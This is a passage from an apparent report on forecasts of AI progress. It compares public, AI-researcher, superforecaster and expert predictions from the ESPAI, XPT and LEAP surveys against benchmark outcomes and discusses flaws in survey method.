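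The choice of 10, 20 and 50 years may have had more influence. If the 54% chance for the first ten years also applied to each later decade, the total chance would be 79% after twenty years and 98% after fifty, but the median answers were 70% and 88%. A careful forecaster could give these lower numbers because failure by 2028 would suggest that the problem was harder than expected. But the same pattern would appear if people chose a fairly high number for the first date and then raised it a little for each later one. In that case, the same people would have given a later forecast if the survey had started with 30 years instead of 10.

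A technical degree made only a modest difference. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median of 50% by 2028, compared with 54% for everyone else. By 2068 the medians were further apart, at 73% and 88%. Both groups answered the same question, though a degree in these fields does not make someone an AI researcher.

### A day's work in software

When the question is about a measurable task, the public seems to expect slower progress than experts do. A benchmark from METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete with a given success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public sample when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more on this benchmark. The median member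 of the public said 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

The three groups made similar forecasts on the same benchmark for the end of 2026. The public expected models to manage tasks of 3 hours, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the public's median forecast for December was already too low in May.

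Taken together, the public's two median answers oddly imply that the public as a group expected progress almost to stop after 2026. It expected the doubling from 1.5 to 3 hours within about eight months, but allowed another ten years for the roughly 1.4 doublings from 3 hours to 8. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps nobody held both views. In November, METR reported that the length of tasks that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% figure has grown at the same rate since May, it passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026, about four years before the experts' date and more than ten before the public's.

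An eight-hour software task is also a much smaller achievement than human-level AI, so anyone who thinks machines will probably beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028 should expect them to handle such a task by then too. Read literally, the 2018 and 2026 answers contradict each other. Wording could explain this, but so could the eight years between the polls or the different respondents, since LEAP's public sample is more engaged than a typical one. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that results on AI depend heavily on sampling, timing and question framing.

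Some comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of wording. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was about 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025). Specialists' answers also shift with the wording. According to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, the researchers who gave 2047 for machines able to do every human "task" gave 2116 when the question was about every "occupation". That 69-year difference is about twice the gap Zhang and Dafoe reported between the American public and the researchers.

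## Surveys of AI researchers compared with what happened

The dates of 2047 and 2116 come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Some of the dates forecast in the early surveys have already passed.

### Who answers, and how their answers become a date

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 answers until 2026, when it summarized the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

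*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. They emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 15% of those people took part, for $50 each. Each researcher got a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short, so each of 39 specific tasks received about 250 estimates.

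A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats gave three points per person on a curve of probability against time. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points and averages the curves into a group forecast. Zhang and Dafoe combined the American public's answers in much the same way.

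Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2045 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The mean is 50%, so the group's date is 2045, although two of the three think the milestone probably won't happen by then. A headline such as "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore gives the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which may differ from the typical researcher's date.

### Milestones that have come due

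The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. The 2016 dates are from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the paper on the first survey.

| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | about 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | Not by 2022 |
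| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2016 | about 2024 | 2021 |
| Translate as well as a fluent speaker with no training in translation | 2016 | 2024 | about 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | about 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2016 | about 2034 | Not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | about 2050 | 2025 |
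| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 | by 2026 |
| Download a language model and fine-tune it | 2023 | 2028 | by 2026 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in popular open-source software | 2023 | 2033 | 2025 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper | 2023 | after 2033 | Unclear |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | after 2033 | Not yet |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | after 2047 | 2026 |

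The forecast for poker was about right. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the form of the game played in the World Series of Poker main event. The forecasts for translation and essays were also close, though people could reasonably disagree by a year or two about when a language model first met each standard.

AI researchers expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. A system built by Axiom Math solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 Putnam contest, some of them after the time limit, about 25 years ahead of the 2016 forecast. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had predicted that the chance of such a result would not reach 50% until around the middle of the century.

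AI also reached programming milestones earlier than researchers had forecast. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. By November 2026, according to METR, public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, which is more than enough time to build a payment website. Whether AI can produce research papers is harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results.

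Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than researchers expected. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would learn to fold laundry before it could write a simple sorting program, but it learned to write the program first.

The Go forecast was about when AI would learn the game as efficiently as a person does, so it was not a failure to predict AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, which had already happened in March 2016. According to the survey question, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. Few laboratories have a reason to attempt such efficient learning in Go, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that it is infeasible. For the same reason, the dates in the last column are upper limits. A laboratory that tried could have done some of these tasks a year or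 more before anyone did.

The thirteen milestones were picked because their outcomes are fairly clear, so accuracy on them can't be a fair score for all 39 tasks. Most of the milestones that arrived early also depend on large language models, so researchers who underestimated that one technology would have forecast nearly all of them too late.

Later surveys provide another check on the 2016 forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks and found that the forecasts for 15 had moved later since 2016. This suggests that the first group was too optimistic, but some of the delays may only reflect how the forecasts were made. AI Impacts kept asking about tasks whether or not AI could already do them, and every fitted curve starts from zero on the day of the survey, so its 50% point always lies in the future. In October 2023, the group forecast still put simple Python programs and history essays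 some way ahead, although people were already using ChatGPT for both. With this method, the date for a task that AI has already mastered will move a little later with every survey.

### How the dates moved

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

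| Group forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Only one of these dates has passed. In 2016 the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2025, and machines did not. An event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this outcome is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

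The 50% date for tasks hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, but more than half of that shift reversed a delay between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' expansion of the survey from two venues to six doesn't explain the change, because in 2023 people who had published at the two original conferences gave a date for tasks within three months of everyone else's.

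Forecasts of nearer milestones changed much less. For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. The date for matching people at everything moved earlier by more than the dates for essays and programming. Researchers who had underestimated language models would have had more reason to move the essay and programming dates, since matching people at everything also requires robots. One explanation is that researchers had little confidence in the distant dates to begin with, so a year of exciting news could change them a lot.

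*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dafoe and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had published at the same two conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every task by 2060. The ESPAI surveys of 2016 and 2022 gave nearly the same date, so the estimate did not depend on one team's recruiting, although Zhang and Dafoe had also worked on the 2016 survey.

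Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. As a group, their forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the sample was small and the change was not statistically significant. Still, there was no sign in 2019 that specialists expected the acceleration that followed, even though OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that February. ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so unlike a standing panel such as LEAP, it can't show whether individuals have changed their minds.

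### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, and the gap was more than 60 years in both earlier surveys. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held similar views.

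The raw answers from 2023 are further apart than the curves suggest. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median reply to each version of the two questions.

| Question asked | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
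| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference, but they point to two features of the survey. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came at the end of a series, after researchers had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

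That series probably made people think of difficult cases. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon, or tried to name the job hardest to automate, will think about "every occupation" more concretely than someone asked only about "every task". But this can't be the whole explanation, because the group's dates for surgeons and for AI researchers, asked about individually, also fell after 2047. Taken literally, the answers mean that machines will do every task better than people years before they can do the job of an AI researcher.

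Asking for years instead of probabilities also changes the result. In the table, researchers asked for a date gave "every task" a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 40 years. AI Impacts fitted curves to the two groups separately and got 17 and 34 years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a similar split the year before, with 29 years from one half of the sample and 46 from the other.

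AI Impacts also made an indirect estimate by asking researchers how long they had worked in their branch of AI and how much of the distance to human performance it had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the typical branch would reach human performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for "every task" and far from the 93 for "every occupation". The result doesn't show which of those figures is right, because nobody knows how many branches have to reach human level before machines can do everything, and 60% of respondents said that progress in their own branch had been speeding up.

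If the two questions describe nearly the same event, at least one of the dates will be wrong by more than 34 years, whenever the event happens. People who cite the survey rarely mention both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. All seven gave the date for tasks, and only one also gave the date for occupations.

### Do the right people answer?

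Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts for its surveys do not reply. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in its *FAQ* that a response rate of around 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and that a similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 got 4%.

A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, illustrated how large the error could be in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If researchers who worry about AI were three times as likely to take part as those who don't, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the true share among all researchers would be only about 20%. Forecast dates would be skewed in the same way if researchers who expected rapid progress were more likely to answer.

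Several facts suggest that the real bias is smaller than that. The invitation to the 2023 survey mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. Just 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they had declined partly because they objected to the likely consequences of such research.

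Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part than average, but neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to when people expected machines to match humans at every task. Those with a first degree from Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than the rest, and they were somewhat less likely to respond. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

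These checks compare AI researchers only with one another. Sarma and colleagues raise a different concern, that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Everyone invited had chosen a career in AI, so the checks can't show how much that choice affects their forecasts. So far, though, the researchers have been too optimistic mainly about robots, and too pessimistic about mathematics and programming.

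### Does the curve distort the answers?

Adamczewski tested the curve fitting behind the group forecast. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. In one bad case, a researcher had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that go through every point, but the group forecast hardly changed because most of the original curves had fitted well enough.

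The averaging method matters more, because the mean is sensitive to a minority with extreme views, and on the question about occupations that minority is large. Researchers' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The average curve therefore rises very slowly, and by Adamczewski's calculation it does not reach 80% until 2843. Using the median researcher's probability for each year removes most of that delay, but it also makes the group look more certain than it is. Adamczewski prefers the median, but with very low confidence that it is an improvement.

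He also recommends merging the two questions with equal weight, since they are nearly the same. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts published this reanalysis on its own site and planned to use his code for later surveys. The 2073 date is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers, and few of the researchers may believe it.

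The experts disagree widely whichever method is used. In the combined data, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Grace accepts that individual researchers who differ this much must be fairly inaccurate on average, and says to treat the survey's dates as rough estimates.

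## Experts, superforecasters and the public answering the same AI questions

AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, so we can't tell from its results whether anyone else would have foreseen the advances in mathematics and programming. In each of two projects, the XPT and LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The institute can now score the groups on the XPT, because enough of its questions from 2022 have known answers, but it is still collecting forecasts for LEAP.

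### How the XPT worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another post by the institute reverses the two numbers. The experts specialised in subjects related to threats to humanity, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The institute also put some of the questions to a separate sample of college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, so the XPT's "public" was better educated than a typical opinion poll sample.

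In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, discussed their forecasts and produced a team forecast. Each team also wrote a wiki that set out the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower ones, and the main points of disagreement.

Rewarding accuracy was difficult because some questions ran to 2100. As a partial solution, the Forecasting Research Institute tried out bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Organisers can check these predictions immediately, but someone may be good at predicting colleagues' opinions without being good at predicting what will happen.

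The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The format may be part of the reason. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous users.

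The experts were also an unusual group. According to other comments on the announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people expect powerful AI soon, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Any difference between the two groups' views on AI could therefore come from ties to this movement as much as from technical knowledge.

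### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three of them were about benchmarks for language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. Models scored much higher on all three than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

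| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. On the three questions, the experts' probabilities have an average log score of −1.25 and the superforecasters' have −2.20 (closer to zero is better). Across those three and a fourth question, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave 9.7%.

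This is the clearest case so far of specialists beating skilled generalists at forecasting AI. But all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so they are weaker evidence than four independent questions would be. The experts weren't very accurate either, giving the actual results an average probability of only about 25%.

There were signs before the XPT that people were underestimating progress on these benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, who had earlier commissioned forecasts on MATH and MMLU, recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first results landed far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. The experts Steinhardt had spoken to also underestimated progress, as did Steinhardt.

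On climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount.

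So the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and were more accurate in the one where progress was fast. A group that was simply more optimistic about technology would have produced the same pattern. Williams gives another hint of such optimism, from a question that can't be scored yet. The experts gave a 12.5% chance of a self-sustaining space colony by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 3%. But the AI and climate specialists were presumably different people, and two fields are not enough to separate general optimism from real insight into AI.

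Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The public sample of college graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap about ten times as large, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

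Pooling forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the two groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts scored about one standard deviation better than the typical individual, or roughly as well as someone who beats 84% of participants.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median forecast probably beat "no change", though the evidence was weak, and it did not beat the trend. These results partly reflect the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A few years without such events can't show which approach is better. For example, if a forecaster gives each of 20 possible disasters a 5% chance and none occurs, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0025, while a baseline of 0% for each scores a perfect zero. If one disaster had occurred, the forecaster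 would have done better, scoring 0.0475 against the baseline's 0.05.

A forecast of "no change" would have been terrible on the AI benchmarks, so the overall result is no reason to expect AI to stand still. The parity between experts and superforecasters is also an average over very different subjects. The three benchmark questions are better evidence of whom to trust about language models than the overall score is, although three questions are a small sample.

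The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help settle the argument about extinction. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy about 2024 and risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, so the XPT gives no reason so far to prefer the experts' 6% or the superforecasters' 1%. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

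### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of whether language models could make biological attacks more likely. Specialists and superforecasters estimated when AI would match teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Both groups' estimates were years too late, as AI had already reached that level when the study came out.

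The specialists may have lacked some of the knowledge the forecast required. Virologists know how hard it is to find out why an experiment has failed, but the forecast also required knowing what the newest AI models could do, which was changing every few months. The superforecasters lacked the laboratory experience and predicted the result no better.

### Who takes part in LEAP

LEAP was designed to avoid some of the XPT's problems. Its organizers put new questions to a standing panel every month and plan to continue for at least three years, repeating some questions to see who changes their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts, alongside the superforecasters and the public sample. The researchers looked for experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology,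 contributors to leading AI models and staff at influential think tanks.

Of the about 4,000 people Murphy and colleagues listed, 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey by the first report. The rate was lowest in industry, at 57 out of 1,640. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that respondents resembled the full list, and their main conclusions did not change. Like AI Impacts' checks on its own surveys, this can correct for differences such as career stage, but not for differences in outlook that a CV doesn't show.

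Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP ties part of its payments to accuracy, using proper scoring rules. Superforecasters put in the most effort, however. In the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. Nearly half of the superforecasters' written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'. If the superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may be one reason.

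For most quantities, panelists give three numbers. The median expert's central forecast was that 18% of American working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030, with a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The survey gave panelists a current share of 2%, but a later version of the study behind that figure put it at about 4.1%. The central forecast therefore implied an increase closer to fourfold than ninefold. Errors in a supplied starting figure carry over into forecasts based on it, and they are hard to distinguish from bad judgement when the forecasts are scored.

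### Where the groups differ

The public usually expects less progress than the experts. On the same question about working hours, the median member of the public said 10%. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

These gaps between medians make the groups look further apart than they are. If someone picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would predict faster progress only 16% more often than chance. The public's caution doesn't seem to come from carelessness. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some of the public, and the more accurate people did not systematically expect more or less progress than the others.

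The superforecasters mostly agree with the experts. The table gives medians, except for the last two rows, which give averages for people who answered both times. Those rows use the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card, level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture.

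| Question | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's largest class of data centres, end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with five or fewer full-time employees each worth $10 billion | Late 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI's impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | Summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same question again | Spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

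The public is not always the most cautious group. It gave the earliest date for when three tiny companies would each be worth $10 billion, and the superforecasters gave the latest. All three groups gave only a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. Forecasts of company valuations may depend as much on expectations about investors as about AI.

The last two rows show how each group responded to about nine months of news. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, and the public hardly moved. In the summer of 2025 the superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, but by the following spring they most often chose "technology of the century", which the experts had favoured all along. In the XPT, four months of argument failed to bring the two groups together on the risk of extinction. Here, news seems to have done more to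 bring them together than argument did in the XPT, although the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

Experts disagree with one another much more than they disagree with the superforecasters. For example, the top quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered using AI would account for more than half of sales of new American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter predicted less than 10%. Across all such questions, about half of the total spread in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Profession explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, which is evidence against the common view that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are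 enthusiastic.

### The 23% chance of "rapid" progress

LEAP's first report wrongly presented its 23% figure for "rapid" progress by 2030 as a probability, and that figure attracted more attention than the report's other results. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, writes prize-worthy books and compresses years of research into days or months.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* raised the first objection, which was that the report had left out the fact that the question asked which of three scenarios would best match reality. Someone can think "rapid" is the closest of the three without expecting everything in it to happen. The institute quickly accepted the objection.

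The second mistake was harder to see. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the report had mixed up three questions:

1. What is the probability that progress will be rapid? The main text presented the answers this way.
2. What is the probability that LEAP's panelists will choose "rapid"? A footnote summarised the question this way.
3. What percentage of the panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030? This is what the survey had asked.

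Consider an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is slower. The average share to expect is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

An expert who believes 23% would get the best expected score by answering 36%, because LEAP scores this question by squared error. If LEAP used the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share this expert thinks most likely.

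If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, their own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. If they trusted the panel's judgement more, the same answer would imply a probability close to 23%. The survey did not ask respondents how reliable they thought the panel was, so nobody can convert their answers into the probability most readers wanted.

Some respondents probably also didn't answer the question as written. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said afterwards that he had misread it. Because the report's own footnote misstated the question, titotal thought many others had probably made the same mistake.

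Ezra Karger, one of the researchers who run LEAP, defended asking forecasters to predict how a panel will vote. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. He added that asking about the panel limits the influence of a stubborn expert who would call progress rapid whatever happened. titotal accepted the need for scoreable questions but pointed out that one number combines a forecaster's view of AI with their view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may be unsure about AI, or may think the panelists will answer at random. titotal suggested first asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, then adding a scoreable question.

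In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger said the mistake did not affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. The mistake affected one question out of 18, but people quoted that question because it was one of the few about the overall pace of AI.

A remaining objection is that even the slowest of the three scenarios was ambitious, with robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected less had no lower option to choose, and reading this scenario may have made the faster ones seem more plausible.

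In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a later study from the institute, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents directly for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The average economist gave slow progress a 38.6% chance. In LEAP, the average expert had expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow". The gap is weak evidence that opinion had changed, since different people answered different questions in the two studies.

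This study surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Disagreement within each group was again much larger than the differences between groups. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. Economists expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI progressed rapidly. They disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about how very capable AI would affect the economy, so benchmark results will resolve only part of this disagreement.

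### How LEAP's forecasts are doing

The institute has published accuracy scores for each group on the XPT, but not yet on LEAP. A few of the LEAP forecasts already look poor, though, and most of those are about what AI systems can do.

The expert forecast that failed fastest was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

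The test had only 15 problems, though, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. When the survey opened, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. A model with a long-run success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. A model with a long-run rate of 20% would do that well about one time in six. The forecast for 2026 is wrong in any case, because the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

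FrontierMath provides a less direct comparison. In 2025, the panel's median expert forecast a score of 75% by 2030, well above the public's 50%, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. AI has since solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which are much harder than problems a student could finish in a week. Solving one famous problem doesn't show what share of a fixed test a model would pass, but the public's forecast now looks much too low, and the experts' looks cautious.

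Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar forecasts for the length of software task that models would complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark at the end of 2026. Their medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours, a range that a model reached before the survey closed. If that length has since grown as fast as METR reported in November for a 50% success rate, it will be about 14 hours at the end of the year. Unless the two measures have grown at very different rates, all three medians were too low by several hours, and the differences between them were so small by comparison that it matters little which group came closest.

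The superforecasters' date for eight-hour tasks on the same benchmark was two years earlier than the experts', although in the XPT they had been more sceptical than the experts about progress on AI benchmarks. They may have learned from that experience or extended METR's trend line. Superforecasters tend to favour that kind of extrapolation, and the XPT participants had failed to beat it.

Superforecasters were in effect the domain experts on one question, which was about forecasting itself. In a LEAP survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat human forecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to describing this view as "bullish". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and argues that the best results come from combining superforecasters with AI.

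Five months later the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, meaning that the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought the best language models were close to the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that they could not compete. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters and so has a stake in this conclusion. Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions.

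By that account, the superforecasters' prediction about their own profession was one or two years too late. The error is smaller than it sounds, because a median date of 2028 leaves a 50% chance that the event will come sooner, and matching superforecasters is not quite the same as beating them. They still erred in the usual direction, expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did, even though they had access to ForecastBench's results and more reason than anyone to follow them.

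## Volunteer forecasters, scenario writers and company leaders on AI progress

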